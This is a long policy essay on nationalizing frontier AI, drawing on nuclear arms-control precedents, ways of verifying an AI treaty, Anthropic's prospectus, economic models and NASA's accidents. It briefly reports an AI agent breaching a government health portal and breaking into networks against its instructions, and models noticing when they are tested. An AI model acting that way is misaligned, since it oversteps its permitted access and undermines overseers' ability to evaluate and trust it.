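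The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report considered a system in which countries kept their own atomic plants and promised not to make bombs, while international inspectors watched them. It rejected this system because the same plants could serve power stations or bombs, so inspectors would have had to work out what the operators intended. It proposed instead that an international authority own the uranium mines and all the dangerous plants, and license countries to do harmless work. Any country that had a dangerous plant would then be in violation, whatever the plant's purpose.

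Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June. He added punishments for violators and barred any country from vetoing them. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only in stages, as the controls came into operation. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed first, and it refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, and the negotiations ended without an agreement.

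The consultants made the best historical case for ownership, but they wanted one owner for the whole world, because national ownership of dangerous plants was the problem they were trying to solve. In 1946 each superpower had a single state-run atomic program, yet they reached no deal because Stalin wanted his own bomb and neither side would move first. One program on each side was not enough, though it might help governments that trusted each other more.

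The consultants' simple test could also work for AI without a change of owner. If a treaty banned every training run above a certain size, inspectors could identify a violation without determining the run's purpose.

### Later treaties and inspections

The later US-Soviet treaties better support the case for a single owner. Only governments commanded long-range missiles, so each side knew that the other could keep its promises. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them.

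However, private companies had built the American missiles, and the treaty applied to private plants too. For 13 years, Soviet and then Russian inspectors monitored what left a rocket-motor plant that the company Hercules ran in Magna, Utah. American inspectors did the same at a Soviet plant in Votkinsk. The US government did not have to take over Hercules to let the inspectors in.

State control also does not stop the state itself from cheating. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its germ weapons program, partly through a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. The convention had no inspections, and although the Soviet government had all the authority it needed to comply, that authority also made the deception easier to organize.

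Civilian nuclear power is the closest precedent for regulated AI companies. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts nuclear material to bombs. Plant operators keep accounts of their material, and inspectors verify these accounts using their own measurements, seals and cameras. These checks, called safeguards, apply no matter who owns the plant. In Japan, for example, private power companies own most of the reactors, and the law requires them to cooperate.

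The IAEA's best-known failure involved a state program. Before 1991, Iraq worked secretly on a nuclear bomb, partly at a complex that inspectors regularly visited. They missed the work because they checked only the material Iraq had declared. The IAEA has since asked countries to accept wider access. The hard part was finding undeclared work, and having a single government run the program did not make that easier.

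### Secrecy and suspicion

Foreign governments would have to guess what a secret American project was for. They can learn a lot about OpenAI and Anthropic from their products, but they would learn much less about a classified project. American officials have already described AI in the language of weapons programs. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, recalls that in 2024 a US commission on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. A few months later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". If Washington then founded a government project, Chinese officials would have good reason to recommend one of their own.

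Supporters can reply that Beijing probably suspects the American companies already, and that a project with a published charter and a standing invitation to inspectors might worry it less. This is plausible, but such a project would have to be far more open than the one the security argument calls for, which would admit only vetted staff and so would have difficulty receiving a Chinese delegation.

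Governments have often shielded their own secret sites while opening private ones. The United States lets the IAEA inspect civilian nuclear plants but excludes sites with direct national security significance. The Chemical Weapons Convention opens private chemical factories to international inspectors, but the 1998 American law that implements it lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security.

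Countries can sometimes count a rival's weapons without learning how they are designed. Under New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but the host could first cover them to hide their design. An AI agreement would need a similar way to protect model weights and code during inspections. Companies would also want to protect these and would resist foreign inspectors. The government can overrule a company, but to open a classified project it would have to overrule its own security agencies.

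A national project would also make accidents more dangerous diplomatically. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal in 2026, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, and Australia could treat this as a company's failure. International law generally holds a state responsible for what its government bodies do, even when they exceed their orders, so the same breach by a government project would be an act of the United States. If such a breach hit a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for an attack. Researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is already unclear how either government would convince the other that a similar incident was not deliberate.

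The alternative is to bind several companies by domestic law, but as of late 2026 the United States has no such law. The companies have signed only a voluntary accord, so the US government can't promise China much about what they will do. A national project could solve this problem, but creating one would also take an act of Congress.

### Checking an AI agreement

Two detailed studies ask how countries could verify an agreement about AI. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work was what the country said it was. They would also have to rule out undeclared work, both in known data centers and at secret sites. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent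 methods:

| Method | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs development, but could fit existing chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate the total work done and rerun samples of what the country declared | Needs development and secure computers for the reruns |
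| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Nearly ready, but depends on how loyal the violators' staff are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Nearly ready, but people may lie well |
| Intelligence | Each country spies on the other | Already in use, but hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues conclude that the methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Countries could probably evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

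Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly conclude that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research first, but that inspectors could visit data centers, count chips and install cameras immediately if countries let them in. They expect that in less than two years engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor that would sit beside each chip and monitor it. They also like the idea of restricting the connections between small groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could still run a model that answers users' questions but couldn't efficiently join thousands of others to train a large model.

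Inspectors could also keep accounts of computing time, much as the IAEA keeps accounts of uranium. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, a forbidden training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours. A data center with 100,000 chips provides 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 190 million of those hours, the other 26 million are too few for a forbidden run. But three such data centers would have 78 million unexplained hours, enough for a forbidden run if someone could combine them.

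The three would be easier to combine if they belonged to one project. If they belonged to competing companies, the companies would have to conspire or the government would have to organize them secretly, and more people would know. The staff of a classified project might also risk prison for telling a foreign inspector anything, so the treaty would have to protect them.

A merger would make other parts of inspection easier. Inspectors would deal with one set of records and one security office, and they would have fewer sites to visit if the project kept its chips in a few places. However, many AI chips are used to serve customers rather than to train frontier models, and inspectors would have to check those separately unless the project also took over the cloud companies.

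Scher and Thiergart assume that governments play a major role in AI development, but they say many of their methods would also work for regulating companies domestically. A more basic problem, whoever owns the AI, is that inspectors might prove that a model passed a test without anyone knowing whether the test measures the danger, because the science of testing AI is still young.

### An allied or international project

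A treaty could also create the project itself. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill compares a coalition of democracies with a US-only government project, regulated private companies, and a UN-led project. He tentatively prefers the coalition. Its main advantage over a US-only project is that no single country would control superintelligence. Each member would insist on checks and balances for fear of being overpowered by the others.

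His founding members are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential for making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to a switch that could shut down the data centers, and each country would hold part of the encrypted weights.

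The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so four of the nine founders could block them. This would be a real limit on American power, but a weak one if the president ignored it and seized the half of the chips that are on American soil.

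MacAskill expects the allies to have some leverage over the United States. They could offer money and researchers, or threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. He suggests that in an extreme case some countries might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centers or even war to stop the United States from proceeding alone. He admits that many such demands look unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed superintelligence was close.

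He also proposes specific terms for rivals, under which China could buy a share as an ordinary member. Countries that stayed out would receive some of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, provided they did no unauthorized training above 10²⁷ operations and attacked no members. A purely national project could make a similar promise, but nobody else would have a vote or a switch to enforce it. China might still see the project as American if the US held 52% of the votes.

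MacAskill models his proposal on Intelsat, a consortium that several countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States took part through Comsat, a company that Congress had created with private shareholders, so even this model did not require state ownership. MacAskill has become more hesitant about the proposal since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Both changes make regulated companies look better by comparison.

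*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) also proposes an allied project, but as the last of four institutions, the first of which is domestic regulation. Governments would first require companies to report frontier training runs and assess their risks, and might later require approval in advance. An international agency would then check that each country's rules met a common standard. Countries without certified rules could not import the most advanced chips. The allied project would be a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies. It would gradually absorb the remaining projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries.

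The first three institutions would work with private developers, so a treaty on inspections would not require a merger first. Belfield thinks chips make this practical, because many steps in their production depend on only one to three companies worldwide. He concedes that the plan would be much less compelling if developers needed less computing power or could spread training over many small sites. This is a serious concern because algorithms keep improving, and either change would also weaken an allied project's monopoly.

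### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun talking about AI safety, although the United States has not put its frontier AI into one government project. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi went a little further at their September 2026 summit, agreeing to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports the same two outcomes. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit did not produce a formal agreement on AI itself.

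Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release as part of the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the Chinese account of the meeting, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

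The most specific result came the next day, when Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Both governments already command their own armed forces, so neither needed more authority to make this promise.

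The incident channel is a better test of whether private ownership hinders international agreements. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to share. A government that ran the only project would hear about accidents sooner, though its officials might be reluctant to tell a rival about their mistakes. A legal duty to report would give Washington most of the same information, and the Super Intelligence Force's charter reportedly raises the question of whether to impose one.

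Larger agreements look unlikely for now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times. At a press conference on November 20, Trump said the United States and China could work together on safeguards, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Nuclear arms control has lost ground even though states own the arsenals. New START expired in February, according to the Egyptian news site elbalad.news (2026), and the joint statement that the United States, Russia and China issued in Shenzhen set no date for binding talks on reductions. A merger would give Trump more direct control over American AI, but he would still have to want a limit before he could offer one to Xi.

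## Profit, public mission and safety

A president who ran the country's only frontier project would also decide its purpose. Many supporters of a merger hope that the project would serve the public instead of shareholders, and that this would make it safer. Their argument assumes that commercial incentives push developers to take less care than would be best for everyone, and that public ownership removes that pressure. There is good evidence for the first premise for catastrophic risks. The second is much weaker, because a public owner can also run short of money and companies have some reasons to be careful that a government lacks.

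### Harms too large to pay for

A company that sells an unreliable model mostly hurts its customers, who can leave. If a model helps a criminal shut down a power grid, most of the victims never bought anything from the company. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality, and the usual remedy is to make the company pay for it. But shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so the company has no financial reason to prevent damage in excess of its own value.

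A precaution that cut the chance of a $20 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $20 billion to society. A start-up worth $10 billion would save only $10 million in expected losses by taking it, while a company worth $2 trillion would save $2 billion. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). If the precaution cost $1 billion, only the larger company would take it. If it cost $5 billion, neither would, although society would still gain $15 billion. High valuations have therefore improved the labs' incentives, provided that courts would make them pay for the damage.

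Insurers could help by refusing to cover careless companies. But *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors that no single insurer could cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either. If the catastrophe were human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. The owners would die too, which gives them a strong personal reason to be careful, but they would have collected the profits beforehand, while most other people would only have shared the risk.

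An opinion article on Common Dreams concludes that the law has to prevent harms like these through licences, independent tests and the power to stop a project. This argument for regulation is equally strong whether or not the state owns the developer.

### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to publish a prospectus describing its business and its risks. Anthropic's became public on October 26, 2026, and is the best evidence so far of the financial pressures on a frontier developer. Lawyers write the risk section partly to protect the company from shareholder lawsuits, so when Anthropic lists a danger there, it is admitting only that the danger is possible.

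Anthropic acknowledged that competition pushes it to keep releasing more capable models and that the returns on its safety research are uncertain, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns AI Could Pose 'Existential Risks to Humanity'*. The first admission is plausible given the finances. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, point out that a frontier model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears, so its developer has little time to earn back the cost of training it. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for each use. Two customers without long-term contracts supplied nearly a quarter of it in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

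Anthropic's revenue in the first three quarters of 2026 was $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Quarterly growth slowed from about 147% to 45%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to users preferring OpenAI's models. Seasonal demand may also have contributed. If Mowshowitz is right, a safety delay that left Anthropic with the weaker model could cost it billions of dollars within a quarter.

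According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, Anthropic has also committed to buy more than $500 billion of computing power from six partners over about a decade, and it can't cancel many parts of these agreements or must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity. The article on Common Dreams gives a secondhand figure of about 80% for the share that Anthropic can't cancel. Mowshowitz counts roughly $800 billion in total commitments in the public version of the filing.

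Anthropic will pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month for computing capacity once all of it is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, or 55% of what Anthropic earned in the third quarter. A pause in training wouldn't waste all of this money, because Anthropic could use the same chips to answer customers' questions. But Understanding AI calculates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its commitments, and it is hard to see how it could earn that much with last year's models.

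Other facts in the filing make the pressure look weaker. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in hand, and the share sale brought in about $79 billion more, so Anthropic could survive a bad year. Public shareholders can't easily force it to hurry, because the seven founders control one special share with 50.1% of the votes and an independent trust appoints most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must by law balance profit against its public mission. When the shares began trading, Amodei promised, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

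In October, Mowshowitz read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. A month later, Anthropic postponed its next big training run by at least six weeks on its own. Competition had already helped persuade Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause, but a rich company with protected founders can resist commercial pressure for a while.

### Commercial reasons for care

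Some commercial pressure favors safety. A coalition of advocacy organizations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm, according to Moran. Customers also want reliable products, especially now that they let AI agents act for them, and an agent that ignores its instructions and breaks into another company's network is unreliable as well as dangerous. Trevor Noren, an investment analyst, told the Los Angeles Times that investors should worry about such misbehavior because it could prevent the companies from growing.

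These incentives are strongest for failures that are frequent, visible and easy to trace. They give a company little reason to look for a flaw that has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster and otherwise has no visible effect. A company that skips the search will usually have the same sales and reputation as one that finds and fixes the flaw. Liability can even discourage the search. If a lawsuit depends on what a developer knew, an internal memo about a danger helps the plaintiff, so executives may prefer that staff not write one.

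So the first premise holds for the harms that matter most in this debate, though it overstates the problem for ordinary ones.

### When a public owner does better

Even if profit makes developers careless, a public owner might do no better. In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny modeled when public ownership works better than private, using prisons as their main example. In their model, the government can't write everything it cares about into a contract. It can specify the number of cells, for instance, but not whether the guards use good judgment.

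The manager can work on two things that the contract doesn't cover. Effort e on cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Effort i on improving the service is worth β(i) to the public. Ownership determines who has to approve the changes. A private owner can cut costs without asking and keeps the whole saving, but to get paid for an improvement he has to bargain with the government, and they split the gain equally. A public manager needs the government's approval for both. Because the government could carry out part of his idea without him, he bargains only over the fraction λ of the gain that would be lost if he left, and gets half of that.

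Each manager adds effort until one more dollar of it earns him only one more dollar. With a prime (′) for the gain or harm from that last dollar, the stopping points are:

| | Cutting costs | Improving the service |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private owner | c′ = 1 | β′/2 = 1 |
| Public manager | λ(c′ − b′)/2 = 1 | λβ′/2 = 1 |

The private owner ignores b′, the damage to quality, when deciding how far to cut costs, so he cuts too far. The public manager takes it into account, because the government would refuse a saving that did more harm than good. But he keeps so little of the benefit that he makes too few savings and improvements. The private owner also improves the service less than would be ideal, though at least as much as the public manager.

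An invented example shows when the balance tips. Let c(e) = 4√e, β(i) = 4√i and λ = 0.5, and suppose that every dollar saved does a fixed amount of harm. The total value to society, after subtracting the cost of the effort, is then:

| Harm per dollar saved | Private owner | Public manager |
|---|---|---|
| $0.25 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| $0.50 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| $0.75 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| $2.00 | −9.0 | 1.8 |

Public ownership is better when each dollar saved causes more than about 63 cents of harm. The last row goes beyond the original paper, which assumes that a saving is always worth at least as much as the harm it causes. With frontier AI, the harm could be far larger than the saving, since skipping a test might save a few million dollars and contribute to a disaster costing trillions.

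Hart, Shleifer and Vishny conclude that the case for public ownership is strongest when cost cuts not covered by the contract do great damage, when innovation matters little, and when companies can bribe the officials who hire them. Private ownership does better when contracts or competition can prevent harmful cuts, when innovation matters a lot, and when patronage or powerful unions weaken the public service. They consider the case for public provision very strong for armies and police, and fairly good for prisons. They prefer private companies for making weapons.

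Frontier AI meets the first condition for public ownership because safety is very hard to specify. Anthropic also told investors that models may notice when someone is testing them, which limits what researchers can learn from the tests. The condition about innovation favors private ownership, because nobody knows how to align a much more capable system, so researchers will have to invent new methods. However, the private owner in the model innovates because the government will pay him for improvements, and hardly anyone pays a lab to reduce the risk of extinction. Private ownership should therefore produce plenty of new capabilities and more reliable products, but much less research on catastrophic risks.

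The result also depends heavily on how hard the staff are to replace. If λ is 1 instead of 0.5, every new idea would be lost without its inventor. The public manager then innovates as much as the private owner, and public ownership is better whenever a dollar saved causes more than 33 cents of harm. Top AI researchers may well be that hard to replace, but a public project would then have to let them bargain for large rewards, which civil service pay scales don't allow.

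The model fits frontier AI imperfectly, because the labs sell to many customers instead of one government. It also assumes that officials refuse savings that harm the public, which depends on what those officials are rewarded for. The more precautions regulation can specify, the less it matters who owns the lab. A law can't simply require a safe model, but it can require a 60-day wait, a minimum number of safety staff or full access for outside evaluators, and inspectors can check all three.

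### Nuclear plants with new owners

Beginning in 1999, American electric utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 working nuclear reactors to companies that charged market prices for power. Critics feared that the new operators would neglect safety to make money. Catherine Hausman tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) by comparing the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same years at those that weren't. This method, called difference-in-differences, keeps a nationwide improvement, such as better equipment, from looking like an effect of the sales.

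Major nuclear accidents are too rare to use as a measure of safety, so Hausman used warning signs: unplanned events that could start an accident, fires, serious enforcement actions by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and workers' exposure to radiation. She found that these measures tended to improve after the sales. The reactors also produced more electricity. In a 2012 study of the same sales, Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated that operating performance rose by about 10%, mostly because the reactors spent less time shut down.

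The new owners had a strong commercial reason to be careful. Safety problems often cause shutdowns, and at a market price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a company loses almost $1 million in sales each day its 1,000-megawatt reactor is shut down. Under the old rules, a utility could usually pass its costs on to its customers.

The study compares weaker profit incentives with stronger ones. People sometimes cite it as a comparison of public and private ownership, but most of the sellers were already private companies with regulated prices. Safety didn't get worse when the profit motive became stronger, which still counts against the first premise. But the NRC has inspectors at every plant and can close it, and AI developers face nothing similar. We also can't tell from the warning signs whether the risk of a meltdown went up or down.

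The same $1 million a day can also give an operator a reason to keep running. In late 2001 NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year for an inspection. Its owner, FirstEnergy, asked for more time, and the NRC let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the wish to spare the company a financial loss had strongly influenced the decision to allow the delay. FirstEnergy's incentive to avoid a shutdown worked against safety because nobody yet knew about the damage, and undiscovered flaws are also the main worry with AI.

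### A public owner with bills to pay

Public ownership removes the pressure for revenue only if taxpayers cover the costs. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which people often suggest as a model for public AI, has a public mission and no shareholders, but it must cover its costs by selling electricity, so it still has a reason to save money on safety. In December 2008, a dike failed at its Kingston power plant and released more than a billion gallons of wet coal ash over the surrounding land and into the Emory River. After earlier leaks, TVA had made cheaper repairs instead of converting the site to dry storage. The cleanup cost more than $1 billion, and in 2012 a federal judge held TVA liable.

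A nationalized Anthropic would face a much larger version of this problem. The government would inherit at least $500 billion of computing commitments unless Congress cancelled the contracts and paid the suppliers damages. It could pay for the computing with taxes or by continuing to sell models. If it kept selling models, officials would have the same reason to want new releases that Anthropic's managers have now.

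### National laboratories, seizure or shares for everyone

Schneier and Sanders want the United States to take over OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors decide that the companies will never make a profit. The government would then split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and the data centers would become utilities, like a city's water supply. Staff would earn civil service pay, and the laboratories would try to make AI useful instead of building AGI.

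That change of goal would probably improve safety more than the change of owner, because a laboratory that isn't trying to build AGI has less reason to train the most dangerous models. But Schneier and Sanders expect some private labs might survive, and researchers who disliked the new pay could move there. Google or Meta would then lead the frontier, with two public laboratories behind them. The market also hasn't failed yet. Anthropic's share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

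In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the state to act now and pay the owners nothing. He sees control of AI as a question of sovereignty and suggests using the Defense Production Act. That law currently lets a president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, but not take a company for free. Porcaro (2026) explains in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the Constitution allows the government to seize almost any property but requires "just compensation". Buying Anthropic at its market value would cost about $2 trillion, more than a quarter of what the federal government spends in a year.

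Porcaro describes a cheaper option, in which the government would take only Anthropic's two special shares. One carries the right to appoint most of the board, and the other carries 50.1% of the votes. Neither has any claim on the profits, so a court might set a low price. Porcaro thinks this is unlikely to happen soon, and a court might reject such an unusual seizure. The seizure would also leave the other shareholders and the computing contracts in place, so the company would still need the revenue even though the president would control it.

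Nationalization under either plan would give the government direct power over AI, and Ackerman himself objects to how deeply the companies have embedded themselves in what he calls the Security State. His case for seizing the companies would be stronger if he could name a public body he trusted to run them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the model of the AI race, wants the government to promise never to nationalize the companies that build AGI. Under the plan in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), people and governments worldwide could buy shares in these companies. The host government would still set safety rules and could halt development. To make the government's promise believable, a company could keep some of its data centers abroad, or several foreign countries could jointly hold keys that switch off the American ones. Bostrom takes no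 position on whether there should be one company or several, so his plan is compatible with consolidation.

He argues that this would be fairer than a national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone owns the same amount, to 1, where one person owns everything. If every American had an equal share of AGI and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for global stock ownership. Both are extremely unequal, and the figures bear more on who would get rich than on safety.

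Bostrom's better safety argument is that the company and the government could restrain each other, whereas a state project would combine their power. He also hopes that foreign investors would have less reason to race against a company they partly owned. But his plan keeps the profit motive, and wide ownership could make it politically harder to slow AI development. The article on Common Dreams warns that once tens of millions of American households own AI shares through their pension and index funds, investors will join the companies in fighting any proposal to do so. Bostrom wants such investors because they would resist a seizure of the company, but they might resist a pause just as hard. A pension fund with shares across the whole economy would also lose from an AI disaster, so it has some reason to favour caution. It would need votes to act on that, and at Anthropic the founders and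 the trust hold nearly all the power.

### Who would pay for past and future harm

Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, suspects that the labs would benefit from state control. According to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026), he argued in a television interview that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have started calling for government intervention so that the state will take over their legal liabilities, for instance for copyright infringement, and support them as free models cut into their sales. The same article notes that Amodei and Altman had asked for regulation, not nationalization. Karp offers a motive but no evidence that either man wants the government to take over his company, and Palantir, which sells software to the government, has its own interest in how Washington treats the labs.

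The legal mechanism he has in mind exists. If a company infringes a copyright while working for the government and with the government's consent, the copyright owner can sue only the United States, and can win money but not an order to stop. The Supreme Court gave military contractors a similar protection in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). If the government approved reasonably precise specifications and the contractor followed them and disclosed the dangers it knew about, victims of a bad design generally can't sue the contractor. They often can't sue the government either, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims over decisions that involve an official's policy judgment. The decision to release a risky model would probably qualify. A national project could therefore weaken the fear of lawsuits as well as the profit motive.

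Companies can also get this kind of help without giving up ownership. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has limited what nuclear operators must pay after an accident, and the operators have kept their reactors and profits. Together they now cover roughly $16 billion, and Congress would decide who paid for anything beyond that.

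## Political and bureaucratic incentives inside a state project

Taking frontier AI away from shareholders would not leave its managers without motives, because they would still have careers, budgets and superiors to think about. Four incentives would probably matter most:

- Political deadlines. Leaders promise a result by a certain date, and managers lose money or standing if they miss it.
- Agency growth. Officials gain staff and influence when their program expands, so they tend to favor expanding it.
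- Military usefulness. Armed forces want systems that do what commanders ask, and may treat a limit on use as a defect.
- Avoidance of blame. Officials suffer for failures that others can trace to them, so they may avoid the risk itself or avoid creating evidence of it.

### Deadlines and the two shuttle accidents

NASA, the US space agency, has no shareholders, and its managers earned nothing extra when a space shuttle launched on time. It still lost two shuttles and 14 crew members, and the official inquiries into both accidents criticized schedule pressure.

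Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, when hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. Rubber rings sealed the joint, and cold made them stiff. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had advised against launching with the rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's executives overruled their own engineers. NASA normally expected its contractors to prove that a launch was safe, but Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that this time they had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe" to launch.

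The presidential commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, traced the pressure to launch to NASA's own promises. NASA had presented the shuttle as routine transport and planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990. It managed nine in 1985, and even then had to take parts from one shuttle to fly another. The commission concluded that Thiokol's executives had changed their minds to accommodate a major customer. AI companies could face similar pressure under the proposed defense-contractor model. The commission also found that nobody outside NASA had pressed for the launch. Managers several levels down know what their agency has promised, so a political deadline can evidently influence them without an order from any politician.

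Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, because a piece of foam had knocked a hole in its wing during launch. By then the International Space Station was billions of dollars over budget, and the White House and Congress had in effect put the program on probation. NASA had promised to launch an important section of the station by February 19, 2004, and managers had a screensaver counting down the days. Foam had hit a booster the previous October, but NASA kept flying without fixing the problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, and managers did not pursue the requests.

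The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had never fixed the organizational faults behind the Challenger accident. The board recommended an independent technical authority, with separate funding and no responsibility for the schedule, to decide when the shuttle could fly with a known defect.

The accidents show that removing the profit motive isn't enough to make managers listen to worried engineers. Companies have deadlines too, so the accidents aren't evidence that government agencies are more reckless than companies. A national AI project would probably start with a promise to beat China, and every intelligence report about a new Chinese model could lead officials to set an earlier deadline.

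### Growth and the Atomic Energy Commission

The economist William Niskanen modeled agency growth in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He assumed that the head of an agency wants the largest possible budget, and that legislators know what its work is worth to them but not what it costs. Suppose the Qth unit of work is worth a − bQ and every unit costs c. The ideal amount is the point where the last unit is just worth its cost:

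Q = (a − c)/b

But the agency can offer legislators a single package to accept or reject, and they will accept it if its total value covers its total cost. The largest such package satisfies aQ − bQ²/2 = cQ, so

Q = 2(a − c)/b

which is twice the ideal amount, provided that the last unit still has some value. If the units were training runs, half of them would cost more than they were worth.

Officials pursue bigger budgets less single-mindedly than Niskanen assumed. Their pay hardly depends on their budgets, and the political scientist Patrick Dunleavy has argued that senior officials often prefer a small, prestigious office to a large one. Niskanen's assumption is more realistic for an agency whose importance depends on one technology.

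A 1954 law made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging a civilian nuclear power industry and protecting the public from it. By the late 1960s electric utilities were ordering much larger reactors, and engineers disagreed about whether emergency cooling water would reach the core if a main pipe broke. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the water didn't reach the core. Milton Shaw, who ran the commission's reactor development, also controlled the money for safety research, and he put much of it into the breeder reactor, a new design the commission wanted to build next. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, experts from the commission's own staff and laboratories testified that they doubted its rules on emergency cooling.

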